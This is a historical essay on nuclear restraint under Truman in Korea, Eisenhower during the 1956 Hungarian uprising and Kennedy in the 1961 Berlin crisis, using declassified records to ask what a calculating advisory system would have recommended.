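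According to Dingman's archival account, an unsent directive existed, but it was conditional, and the bases it covered were in China. Bradley withheld it on purpose, and Ridgway later received a similar one. Cumings's own article also describes a conditional order to retaliate. Nothing in either account suggests that Truman ordered an atomic attack and that a clerical failure stopped it.

The argument about a reliable commander has better support, since Bradley used it himself. When the Joint Chiefs were reluctant to endorse the dismissal, he told them that Washington needed complete trust in its field commander if nuclear operations were possible. They agreed on 8 April. Dingman concludes that sending the bombs helped Truman win the Chiefs over by showing that he objected to MacArthur's public statements and not to the strategy behind them. The historian Alex Wellerstein reaches a similar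 view in his 2025 book on Truman. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain in which the military got custody of a few bombs and Truman got rid of MacArthur.

Cumings's reading is that Truman changed commanders to make the bombs usable. The other reading is that he moved the bombs so that the dismissal would be accepted. The second fits the timing better, because the dismissal went ahead while the alarm subsided. It also fits Dingman's finding that Truman's description to Dean was more frightening than the intelligence reports Truman was receiving. Truman could still have had both motives, and the deployment was not only for show, since a second group of bombers went out in late April and crews flew over Manchurian airfields in June to collect target data before the force went home.

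The details should be treated with some caution. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein warned that historians keep repeating pioneering work from the 1980s and 1990s without checking its sources. Dingman's article and much of Cumings's research date from that period.

### Whether Truman turned down serious advice

Truman's decisions on nuclear use give only weak support to the first premise, that leaders declined to use force when doctrine or their advisers favoured it. The Joint Chiefs advised against atomic weapons in July and again, with exceptions, in December, and Truman followed their advice. When they asked for conditional authority in April, he granted it. Doctrine did not call for nuclear use either, since NSC-30, a National Security Council paper of September 1948, left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president in the particular circumstances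 and ruled out any automatic policy.

There was support for the bomb outside the Joint Chiefs. MacArthur wanted it available, some members of Congress called for it, and *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* reports that a majority of Americans favoured using it in Korea in November 1951. But Truman sided with his senior military advisers, so he was not defying the conventional wisdom of his day in the sense meant in the Brookings commentary.

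The premise is better supported for the conventional war. MacArthur wanted to attack China directly, and on 4 April the Joint Chiefs urged immediate preparations for air and naval action against it. Truman kept the war in Korea, and his dismissal of MacArthur was unpopular. Klein reports that the White House received more than 5,000 telegrams in the first day, three-quarters of them backing MacArthur, and that Truman's approval rating fell to 22 per cent.

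Ferguson believes that the country suffered as well, because Truman prolonged the war by limiting it. He argues that armistice talks dragged on for two years because China had no reason to fear anything worse, and that Eisenhower's later nuclear threats may have ended the war. Forces News replies that threatening to escalate is different from escalating, and that MacArthur wanted to escalate.

The events of 1951 also do little to support Ferguson's argument. The Chinese launched their largest ground offensive so far after Truman had sent the bombers, and the speech that opened the way to talks came as the bombers were going home. Dingman thinks Beijing more likely changed its strategy because its offensives had failed. But it is unclear whether Chinese leaders knew that the bombers carried atomic weapons, so the deployment was a poor test of how an open threat would have worked. Ferguson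 may be right that escalation would have shortened the war in Korea, but to show that it was the better choice, he would also have to show that it carried little risk of a much larger war.

### Aversion and calculation

Wellerstein's work gives the strongest support here for the second premise, that something other than calculation held leaders back. In the summary of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) describes Truman as deeply hostile to nuclear weapons, which he associated with the slaughter of civilians, and as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the century. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because he did not like killing "all those kids". *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, also quotes him in 1948 refusing to treat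 the bomb as a military weapon because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He made the same point at the news conference in 1950, during a military disaster.

Other evidence suggests that the aversion had limits. On the first night of the war, Truman asked about attacking Soviet bases, and in April 1951 he approved conditional retaliation. According to Ferguson, in January 1952 he advocated an ultimatum threatening to eliminate Moscow, Peking and a list of other cities, but never delivered it. Dingman grants that Truman was sensitive to the moral problem but thinks he still regarded atomic weapons as usable. The most natural reading is that Truman's revulsion made him more reluctant to use the bomb but did not lead him to rule it out.

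In mid-November 1950, State Department officials concluded that the probable harm from using atomic weapons in Korea, including a divided UN, lost respect in Asia and war with China, far outweighed the military gains. In his memoirs, Truman also explained his opposition to MacArthur by predicting the consequences of escalation. He expected the Chinese to react to the bombing of their cities as Americans had reacted to Pearl Harbor. Supplies would keep coming from Russia, so MacArthur would next have to attack Vladivostok and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Truman concluded that MacArthur was ready to risk general war, and added, "I was not." Domestic politics also favored restraint in December, when Truman could best repair the damage from his news conference by visibly keeping control.

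Because revulsion and calculation both favoured restraint, the outcome can't show which of them caused it. A better test would be a moment when calculation favoured force. Something close to one came on 25 January 1951, when Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told the National Security Council that American nuclear superiority was a wasting asset, best used before the Soviet stockpile grew. His argument resembles the case for preventive war that people attribute to von Neumann, and nobody at the meeting objected. Truman did not start a preventive war. However, Smith may have meant using the advantage for diplomatic pressure, which is roughly what the administration did that spring.

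### What a calculating system would have advised

The estimates available to Truman allow a rough reconstruction of what a machine would have calculated, though these historians do not make that comparison. The size of the arsenal would not have ruled out force. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs when the war began and, by Cumings's figures, at least 450 by the end of 1950, compared with 25 on the Soviet side. MacArthur's 34 would have used less than 8 per cent of them.

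The risk of Soviet intervention mattered much more. In July 1950 Truman told his cabinet that the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers". He was speaking loosely, but suppose a designer had entered the remark as a 30 per cent chance that they would fight. Using the bomb to save Korea would then have had the lower expected loss only if general war was less than about 3.3 times as bad as losing Korea. With a 1 per cent chance of Soviet intervention, the limit would have been 100 times. The Joint Chiefs doubted that the bombs would be decisive, and if the bombs had only an even chance of saving Korea, both limits would halve.

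General war looked far worse than that. Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the attack, had estimated before the war that it would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission. A British minister expected the Soviet army to reach the English Channel. After the dismissal, MacArthur's superiors secretly told senators that the United States lacked the capability to win another world war. A system with these estimates would probably have advised holding back unless the army in Korea faced destruction, as the Joint Chiefs did in December. It would have made that exception because losing an army is a much bigger setback than losing ground.

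April 1951 is more worrying, because the reports Truman described to Dean could have led a system to conclude that war was coming anyway and that it should attack first. Closely parked aircraft also make a tempting target. Dingman thinks Truman may have discussed pre-emption with Smith that day. American intelligence believed that the largest threat was a force of 200 bombers the Soviet Union had moved into Manchuria, but according to Cumings, scholars who have seen the Soviet documents found no such deployment. Truman and the Joint Chiefs moved bombs to Guam and waited. A system could have recommended the same thing if its designers had included waiting among the options and counted the information gained by waiting as a benefit.

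The directive on retaliation was already close to a rule that a machine could follow. Dingman describes its trigger as a major air attack from outside Korea, which never came. Cumings and Jang describe a broader trigger that also included the arrival of large new Chinese forces. Under that wording, a machine with authority to act might have classified the Chinese spring offensive as meeting the condition, but no atomic strike followed the offensive. Bradley kept the directive from MacArthur for a similar reason, as the Joint Chiefs feared that he would act on it too soon.

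### Civilian custody

Much of the restraint in Korea came from law and the chain of command rather than from anyone's feelings that winter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept atomic bombs in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission unless the president ordered a transfer, so MacArthur could ask for 34 bombs but did not control any. His requests also had to pass through the Joint Chiefs. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998) describes them as the agency through which Truman controlled the strategy of the war.

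Wellerstein traces this arrangement to Truman's revulsion. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* quotes a passage in which Wellerstein concludes that Truman took authority over nuclear weapons into his own office because he "wanted the power to make sure they were not used again". If so, the second premise is partly true, but Truman's revulsion had its main effect years before the crisis, when he resisted the military's requests for custody of the weapons. Denying custody would restrain a machine as well as a general, because neither can use a weapon that somebody else holds.

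Civilian custody protects only as long as the holder refuses to hand the weapons over. According to an official history in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*, Dean regarded the transfer of April 1951 as the end of his commission's civilian responsibility for part of the stockpile. Truman never let the military have more than nine complete bombs. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000.

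## Eisenhower and the Hungarian uprising, 1956

On 23 October 1956 students in Budapest marched to show support for reformers in Poland. By night the march had become an armed uprising against Hungary's Soviet-backed communist government. Soviet troops crushed it after twelve days. President Dwight Eisenhower had campaigned in 1952 on liberating Eastern Europe, but he sent the rebels no arms. The historian Ronald Landa examined his reasons in *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a draft study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

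### What Washington knew

The uprising followed a confrontation in Poland. On 19 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Warsaw unannounced while Soviet units advanced on the city. Poland's new leader, Władysław Gomułka, promised to remain a loyal ally, and Khrushchev halted the troops. The State Department had lost contact with its embassy and followed events through the press. Landa thinks Gomułka's success strengthened the American inclination to stand back if something similar happened elsewhere.

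Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described that policy on television on 21 October. He said he doubted that the United States would send troops into Poland or East Germany, because doing so would start a world war and probably wipe out the people the troops were meant to help. The administration had therefore all but ruled out military intervention two days before the shooting began in Budapest.

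Budapest lost its telegraph and telephone links with the outside world within hours of the start of the fighting. The American Legation, a diplomatic mission ranking below an embassy, had no radio transmitter. Hungary had refused to allow one because the FBI would not let Hungarian diplomats in Washington have one. Few of the Legation's reports got through until 29 October, when two of its staff carried copies to Vienna. By then the reformist communist Imre Nagy had returned to power, and the Hungarian government had asked Soviet troops to restore order.

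On 30 October the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told the American ambassador in Moscow that Soviet forces had orders to leave Budapest. Bohlen (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, reported the statement as unqualified but added that the Soviet leaders looked glummer than the day before. Earlier that day Bohlen had asked Washington for any reliable information on Soviet troop movements. The American air attaché in Budapest expected Moscow to insist on crushing the revolution completely.

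The attaché was right. The Soviet leadership changed course on 31 October. Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and a much larger Soviet force attacked on 4 November. Landa cites one count of 2,000 Hungarians killed, 17,000 wounded, 13,000 imprisoned or deported and 229 executed. Another source puts the executions as high as 600. Nearly 200,000 people fled, from a population of just under 10 million. More than 700 Soviet soldiers also died.

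### The council meeting of 26 October

The National Security Council met on the morning of 26 October, according to the State Department's *The Polish Crisis and the Hungarian Rebellion, October 20–November 3, 1956*. Eisenhower worried that as Soviet control of the communist satellite states fell apart, the Soviet leaders might take very serious measures and even "precipitate global war". He had Hitler in mind, who kept fighting in the last months of the Second World War although he had plainly lost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also discussed whether a serious Soviet defeat would lead Moscow to act rashly.

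Eisenhower's fear was unusual because governments in most crises worry about what will happen if they attack or give way. In 1956 the United States had done very little and the Soviet Union was losing ground, but Eisenhower thought the Soviets might become dangerous if they lost too much.

Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, proposed direct talks with the Kremlin and wanted to tell Zhukov that the Western powers would make no warlike move against the Soviet Union. Dulles resisted, arguing that the revolution was already going in a direction that suited American policy. But in a speech in Dallas on 27 October, Dulles said that the United States did not look upon Poland and Hungary as potential military allies. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956), he and Eisenhower agreed that Bohlen should draw the Soviet government's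 attention to that statement at the highest level he could reach. Dulles warned in the same call that they must do nothing that would look to the satellites like selling them out.

If Soviet leaders feared that an independent Hungary would join NATO, the assurance gave them less reason to hold on to the country. It also suggested that they could keep Hungary by force without having to fight the Americans. Nobody can tell from the timing which effect was stronger, because Israel attacked Egypt on the day of the call and Nagy's government was moving further from Moscow all that week.

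The Soviet records cast some doubt on the comparison with Hitler. *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (Malin, 1956) records the Soviet leadership's debate about Hungary on 28 October. Khrushchev argued for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops, partly to avoid the sort of trouble that Britain and France faced in Egypt. That does not look like a government preparing to respond to defeat with a catastrophic war. But the Soviet leaders had not yet concluded that they would lose Hungary, so the notes can't show how they would have behaved if they had.

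### The options officials raised

The most dangerous proposal came from an official whom Landa identifies as probably Robert Amory of the CIA. He wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum backed by tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a combat zone. The targets would have been the Soviet supply routes into Hungary. The National Security Archive (2017), which published Landa's study, describes this as a threat to use the weapons, while Current Affairs' *U.S. Deliberation During Hungary’s 1956 Uprising Offers Lessons on Restraint* describes it as a suggestion to use them. The difference would have mattered little in practice if Moscow had rejected the ultimatum.

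Few officials supported stronger action. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and brother of the secretary of state, said privately that undue caution should not hinder the United States. Gordon Gray, an assistant secretary of defence, asked whether the policy of not antagonising Moscow needed rethinking. The deputy secretary replied that the United States could not help "unless we are willing to risk a full-scale atomic war". The council's Planning Board rejected covert aid to the rebels, a redeployment of American forces as a warning, and an attempt to detach Albania and Czechoslovakia from the Soviet bloc. The rebels asked for weapons, but the Pentagon never seriously considered sending any.

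Geography also made intervention harder. Hungary had no border with any NATO country, so American troops in West Germany would have had to cross either neutral Austria or communist Czechoslovakia. On 30 October, American intelligence agencies counted 22 Soviet divisions in East Germany and two in Hungary (CIA, *Probable Developments in East Europe and Implications for Soviet Policy*, 1956). A war over Hungary would probably have spread to Germany, where the Soviet army was strongest. Smuggling arms through Austria was more plausible, particularly since desertions from the Hungarian army to the rebels were heaviest in the west of the country.

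Several officials proposed a diplomatic bargain. Stassen, Richard Davis of the State Department and a senior NATO official suggested a neutral Hungary, on the model of Austria or Finland, with a guarantee that it would never join NATO. Others talked about withdrawing American troops from continental Europe or closing bases in Britain and Spain. A working group at the American embassy in Vienna recommended offering to withdraw from Italy, but nobody passed the recommendation on to Washington. The Dallas assurance came closest to these ideas, though it included neither a treaty offer to Moscow nor any demand in return.

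Hungary is therefore a doubtful case for the first premise. Eisenhower did decline to act, and his side lost something as a result. But the nuclear ultimatum lacked serious backing, with only one known advocate, and the body that examined covert aid advised against providing it.

### Suez and the election

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then joined in, hoping to regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. This put the United States at odds with its two main European allies while it was trying to organise a common response on Hungary. Both allies had already been reluctant to act. France opposed any United Nations committee of inquiry because it could set a precedent for investigating French rule in Algeria, and the British Foreign Office wanted to wait for a General Assembly session on 12 November. On 30 October, the CIA and the other intelligence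 agencies warned that a Western quarrel over the Middle East might make Soviet leaders feel freer to act in Eastern Europe.

Landa finds that the evidence weighs against some critics' charge that the administration took Hungary to the United Nations to win votes from Americans of East European descent in the presidential election on 6 November. Dulles wanted to act by 26 October, before Soviet forces could end the fighting over the weekend. Eisenhower preferred to wait for allied support so that the move would not look like electioneering, and he told Dulles that the worst thing would be to seem "guilty of spurious interest".

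The election may have caused a few days' delay at the United Nations, but it does little to explain Eisenhower's refusal to use force. His opponent, Adlai Stevenson, proposed nothing more aggressive than sending teams of United Nations observers.

### Prudence and its critics

Landa argues that the administration followed a considered policy of keeping discontent alive in Eastern Europe without provoking an outbreak that Soviet troops would put down with heavy bloodshed. The written record from before the crisis supports him. In July the National Security Council (1956) considered a draft policy paper that described Soviet domination of the satellites as firm. A draft annex, quoted by the Wilson Center, called for "encouraging evolutionary change" and for American-funded radio stations to avoid inciting "premature revolt". Vice President Richard Nixon was less cautious at the meeting. Eisenhower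 approved a slightly modified version of the draft on 18 July.

Critics answer that Hungarians could not read secret policy papers. They had heard the promises of 1952, and they listened to Radio Free Europe, an American station that broadcast to the Soviet bloc. These critics think it was hypocritical to encourage resistance for four years and then do almost nothing when it came. A few months later, a bipartisan group in Congress complained that the leader of the free world had "stood by".

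In reply, Landa cites a survey of more than a thousand people about why Hungarians had been willing to attempt an uprising. Forty per cent named Poland's example as the most important reason, and only 11 per cent named encouragement from the West. This is good evidence that American broadcasts did not start the revolt. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they raised false hope, because the question was about why people rose, not what help they expected afterwards.

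Landa attributes much of that hope to Western radio reports about the United Nations, which decided during the Suez crisis to send an emergency force to the Middle East. But the General Assembly took up that plan only in the first days of November, so news of it could have encouraged Hungarians at the very end of the revolution, but hardly in October.

Landa also criticizes the administration. The July paper stated that no underground group in the satellites could sustain coordinated resistance, and officials made no plans for an uprising that lasted more than a few days. Early in the crisis, Eisenhower rejected a recommendation to call a special meeting of the National Security Council to consider possible responses. He "let the matter slide", in words quoted by the National Security Archive, which reduced the urgency. Landa calls the diplomatic effort feeble and dismisses one official's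 claim that the government had considered every possible solution.

He still concludes that caution averted a clash between East and West that would probably have been a far greater disaster than the end of Hungarian democracy. This is a convincing defence of the decision not to fight, but it doesn't excuse the failure to offer neutrality. An offer would have carried little risk of a clash and might have given Soviet leaders a reason to leave.

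### Risk assessment and compassion

Most of the reasons recorded in 1956 count against the second premise, that something other than calculation held leaders back. During the Polish crisis, a member of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff compared the risks and gains of two courses. Stirring up trouble until Soviet troops intervened might bring many gains but carried "very sizable risks", whereas patience offered smaller gains "at virtually no risk". Dulles reasoned in much the same way on television, as did the deputy secretary of defence in private. A calculating system given the same estimates could have reached the same conclusion.

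There is no sign that a nuclear taboo influenced Eisenhower much. He had publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons over the Taiwan Strait the year before, so he did not find their use unthinkable.

The role of compassion is harder to determine, because it was a reason both to intervene and to stay out. Demonstrators filled a New York block to urge Eisenhower to intervene, and reports of Soviet atrocities were a reason to help. Dulles believed that intervention would kill the people it was supposed to save, and British officials feared that even a debate in the Security Council would encourage Hungarians to keep fighting with no hope of winning. The compassion that Brookings credits to human leaders might well have started the larger war in Hungary's case.

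Eisenhower thought a frightened Soviet leadership might risk general war. He had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe while Hitler fought on, and that experience led him to take the possibility more seriously than US intelligence did. In their estimate of 30 October, the CIA and the other agencies thought Moscow unlikely to raise the risk of general war deliberately unless the United States openly intervened or obviously prepared to. They believed Soviet leaders knew they would suffer unacceptable damage in a nuclear exchange. The analysts were more concerned that troop movements and alerts would set off a series of moves leading to accidental war, most probably in East Germany.

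Eisenhower's fear and the agencies' estimate were different reasons for caution. If the estimate was right, the United States mainly needed to stay out and keep the armies calm. But staying out might not be enough if Eisenhower was right, because Moscow would also need some assurance about what it stood to lose. The president's analogy thus helps explain the message to Moscow, which a system working from the estimate alone would have had less reason to send.

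This should not be overstated as a human gift. By 1945 Hitler had enemy armies on his own territory and nothing to gain from stopping, and Khrushchev was not in that position. Analogies with the 1930s were also leading others towards war. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared Egypt's president to the fascist dictators and concluded that he had to act before it was too late.

### A system rewarded for rollback

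Suppose a machine had advised Eisenhower, and its designers had taken the promise of liberation literally and rewarded it for every reduction in Soviet power. A simple scoring model would count the Soviet loss of Hungary as a gain, and the loss of Poland and Czechoslovakia as larger gains. It would include no penalty for Moscow losing too much. A game-theoretic system would identify the danger Eisenhower feared only if its designers had specified that Soviet leaders preferred a general war to losing their empire.

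Such a machine might also favor encouraging a revolt that was bound to fail, if its score counted damage to Soviet influence but not Hungarian lives. Moscow lost the support of many Western communists when it invaded, and staff at the American mission to the United Nations thought that a Soviet veto would raise American prestige. Dulles rejected encouraging such revolts in a speech he drafted on 18 October, writing that the United States had never aimed to provoke revolutions that superior forces would put down bloodily.

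Adding a penalty for general war would rule out the nuclear ultimatum, but it would not settle whether to send covert arms. The agencies had tied the danger of deliberate war to overt intervention, and smuggling rifles was covert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free Hungary is worth 10 units, a general war is worth minus 10,000, and the rifles improve the rebels' chances by five percentage points. The expected gain is 0.5 units, so the machine should send the rifles unless they raise the probability of war by more than 1 in 20,000. No analyst in 1956 could estimate a risk that finely. "Unlikely" in an intelligence paper could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and if the rifles added either risk, it would be far too high to justify sending them.

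The machine's advice would also have depended on which American policy it had been given. Liberation had been a theme of public speeches since 1952, but the secret paper of July 1956 recorded a preference for gradual change. The difference resembles the gap between public threats and private doubts that Panda and Reddie describe. By July 1959 a State Department report on policy in the region stated that the use of force, including incitement to revolution, was not in prospect, and that policy rested on evolution rather than liberation. A system given the objective of evolution in October 1956 would have advised the restraint that Eisenhower showed.

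A program might even have served Eisenhower better in diplomacy. If it had listed each proposal with its likely drawbacks, it would have had no reason to leave out a neutral Hungary just because the revolution seemed to be going well. It could also have included the Vienna group's offer to withdraw from Italy, if someone had given it the cable.

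## Kennedy and the Berlin Wall, 1961

The United States had owed Hungary no military help, but it had made a public commitment to West Berlin, which lay well inside East Germany. American, British and French troops had been in the city since 1945. In 1958 Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany that would end their right to stay. He renewed the threat, with a December deadline, when he met President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a Cornell University Press biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, Khrushchev dared Kennedy to start a war over Germany if he wanted one. Soviet notetakers left the remark out of their transcript.

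Kennedy doubted that NATO could credibly promise to hold West Berlin with conventional forces. The West had a few thousand soldiers there, and the Soviet forces nearby could have overrun them in days. American policy therefore depended on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson, drawing on a report by Nitze, urged Kennedy to declare a national emergency and ask for a large increase in the defence budget. In late July Kennedy announced an extra $3.2 billion for defence but declared no emergency.

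### The border closes

On 13 August East German police closed the border around West Berlin with barbed wire and rubble. They had not yet poured any concrete, and allied troops could easily have knocked the barriers down. Nitze belonged to what McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, called the "hard wing" of officials working on Berlin, but even he thought removing the barriers was too dangerous. Intelligence reports suggested that East German and Soviet divisions were quietly moving to encircle the city. Nitze reasoned that if Moscow had only wanted to intimidate the West, it would have moved them more openly.

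Kennedy could accept the barrier because it took away no Western right he had promised to defend. The Western garrisons stayed in West Berlin, and the routes to it from West Germany remained open. The Wall was a disaster for East Germans, who could no longer leave, but it eased Soviet worry about East Germany's loss of people to the West. By the definition of restraint used here, the decision of 13 August is a weak example, since the use of force had little serious support and the American side gave up little.

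Writers often quote Kennedy as saying that a wall was a hell of a lot better than a war. The line comes from a memoir that his aides Kenneth O'Donnell and David Powers published in 1972, almost nine years after his death. It fits what he did, but it is a recollection by loyal friends, not a record from August 1961.

The crisis continued after the Wall went up. On 17 August Kennedy told Allen Dulles, still director of the CIA, to brief former president Eisenhower on Berlin, as Eisenhower's son recorded (Eisenhower (1961), in *Memorandum of Conference with Former President Eisenhower*). Khrushchev did not drop his December deadline until 17 October. Ten days later American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing on Friedrichstrasse, in a dispute about Western officials' access to East Berlin. The White House had been worried about the crossing for weeks, and National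 Archives' *The Berlin Crisis of 1961* lists a presidential memorandum about it dated 14 September. Both sides withdrew their tanks without firing.

### One plan for every war

If fighting had broken out and gone badly, Kennedy would have had one nuclear war plan. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined the plans of the Air Force, Navy and Army and took effect in April 1961. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on it in mid-September. The text of the briefing survives, with cuts, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies to 3,729 installations. Many were close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all.

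The planners had used a method much like a scoring model's. They divided about five million points among all the targets according to importance, and placed the aiming points so that a strike on each would destroy as many targets as possible. They then assigned the most important aiming points to the forces most likely to survive and reach them.

Kennedy heard that the plan had 14 options, which differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare. With almost no warning, 1,004 aircraft and missiles would carry 1,685 weapons, and with 14 hours or more, 2,244 would carry 3,267. The president could order the forces to spare most targets in Eastern Europe, or a whole category such as cities, but the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" if he did. Later waves depended on the damage done by earlier ones, nobody could rework the plan quickly once it had begun, and weapons held back might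 not survive to be used. The Chiefs also doubted that Moscow would notice the difference. About 800 of the aiming points were military, but many of these lay near cities, and fallout would kill millions of people in any case.

In June the Joint Chiefs had estimated the plan's effects. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, published their figures after the government declassified them in 2011. The full force would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. The blog puts this at 108 million people, although 54 per cent of the population it cites, 217 million, would be about 117 million. The attack would also kill about 104 million people in China, whether or not China had entered the war, and cause 2.6 million casualties in Poland. Yet even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic forces.

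The plan had already caused alarm in the previous administration. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports that when Eisenhower received his first report on the plan, he said that it frightened the devil out of him. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that it did not distinguish between communist countries that were fighting the United States and those that were not. The plan's standards of destruction would have required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945.

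### Kaysen's study

On 5 September, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, set out the problem for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). It starts with a plausible sequence of events in which the Soviets block access to West Berlin, NATO sends three divisions across the East German border, and the Soviets drive them back. Kaysen asked whether killing more than half of the Soviet population was really an appropriate next step, and whether the president would be ready to take it.

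He also criticised the planners' idea of victory. By their reasoning, the United States would "somehow or other" have won if it lost 30 per cent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 per cent. This idea is very close to Wiener's example of a machine that wins on points while its country perishes, but the military staffs had arrived at it without a learning machine.

Kaysen's first practical worry was a false alarm. American bombers could take off on warning and fly for about six hours before reaching the line where they needed a further order to attack. If the president recalled them at that point, they would need about eight hours on the ground before flying again. Much of the rest of the force would have taken off as well. Moscow might therefore stage a feint to catch the bombers out of position. Kaysen also feared that once the force was in the air, officials would refuse to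 believe that any alarm was false, because turning back would leave the force exposed. A machine that took this exposure into account could also be biased against judging an alarm false.

Kaysen's second proposal was a limited first strike, for use after a major defeat on the ground in Europe. It depended on the Soviet Union having few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Kennedy had campaigned on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but by September Kaysen thought it safe to assume that there were at most eight Soviet ICBM sites, of which the United States could so far target only four. The American Prospect (1994) describes intelligence from late 1961 that showed four missiles.

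Kaysen allowed two aiming points for each of the eight sites, which made 16. He added 46 home bases for bombers and 26 staging bases that they would have to fly through to reach America, for a total of 88. Censors removed one of his assumptions, but it appears in a summary by William Smith, an Air Force officer on Taylor's staff (Smith (1961), also titled *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*). The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 points. These included 21 pairs close enough together for one bomber to hit both points, so 41 bombers would be enough. The United States would have to send 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way.

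The bombers would spread out, fly low to avoid radar and arrive over their first targets within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen thought the raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. Most of the American force would stay in reserve. Washington would tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets, that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones, and that it was ready to offer terms.

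Kaysen admitted how little of this anyone knew. He called the allowance for losses "quite arbitrary". There might be more missile sites than he had counted, the bombers might have moved to other bases or be in the air, and submarines might be at sea. Outcomes could range from complete success to early detection, after which most of the Soviet force could take off. He assumed that a single Soviet ICBM carried seven megatons, and just a few megatons falling on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, mainly because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

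The raid therefore had to be almost perfect. As in Kahn's imagined attack on American bases, a small chance of failure at each target would leave a large chance that at least one survived. If each of the 62 first-wave points independently had a 99 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying them all would be about 54 per cent. At 95 per cent it would fall to about 4 per cent. The average chance of destruction in SIOP-62, which assigned several weapons to many targets, was 87 per cent.

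Kaysen argued that the president might have to choose between this raid and SIOP-62, rather than between attacking and holding back. The raid would kill perhaps a hundredth as many Soviet citizens as SIOP-62, but compared with not attacking, it would kill half a million people and put American cities at risk. A reader could therefore see the same calculation as a case for moderation or for aggression, depending on which alternative they had in mind.

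Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin of the White House staff saw the danger in that and criticised the study. Kaysen, who later played Khrushchev in one of Schelling's Berlin wargames, answered them in a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He granted that making a plan might be a first step towards using it, but thought his critics had overlooked another kind of error, that having only an enormous plan might make an enormous attack more likely. He said he had wanted to see what a small strike would look like, not to carry one out, and that he had never been very confident in it. By 1986 he was no longer sure the question had a sensible answer.

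### Questions from the president

On 19 September, Taylor gave Kennedy the summary of Kaysen's study and sent Lemnitzer a list of questions for General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command. Part of the list survives in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. The questions were meant to explore, among other weaknesses, the United States' inability to carry out a surprise first strike on Soviet military targets alone. Kennedy also wanted to know whether attacking the missiles aimed at Europe would make the target list too long for surprise.

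Most of the other questions were about control. Could he stop the attack if the enemy surrendered? If one weapon destroyed a target, could the Air Force call off the others? What would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm? In one question, he expressed concern about "my ability to control our military effort once a war begins".

Power met Kennedy the next day. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) summarises the brief record of the meeting, the only one available. Power doubted the latest estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 ICBM launch pads and wanted to resume spy flights to look for more. He thought there was a risk of a Soviet surprise attack. He advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets.

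Power's argument for a first strike depended on war being "inevitable", since force would then have the lower expected loss. He was poorly placed to judge whether it was, and he recommended the strike while insisting that American intelligence had missed some of the missiles it would have to destroy.

The record does not show Kennedy commenting on the advice. He asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. Lemnitzer replied a week later that a launch could take up to three hours from routine standby, but five to ten minutes with alert crews, warm equipment and fuelled missiles. Kaysen's raid allowed 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last, and in his draft instructions he told the planners to assume that both sides were already on high alert. Some Soviet missiles could therefore have been launched before the bombers had finished.

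On 11 October Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms as a whole. He considered SIOP-62 far better than any earlier plan, and said the next version would improve matters. He accepted the need for flexibility, but argued that forces that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. He did not object to striking first, since pre-emption was already part of American planning. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection of the limited strike, which left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive strike. The next version did little to fix this, and one insider later described it as "five choices for massive retaliation".

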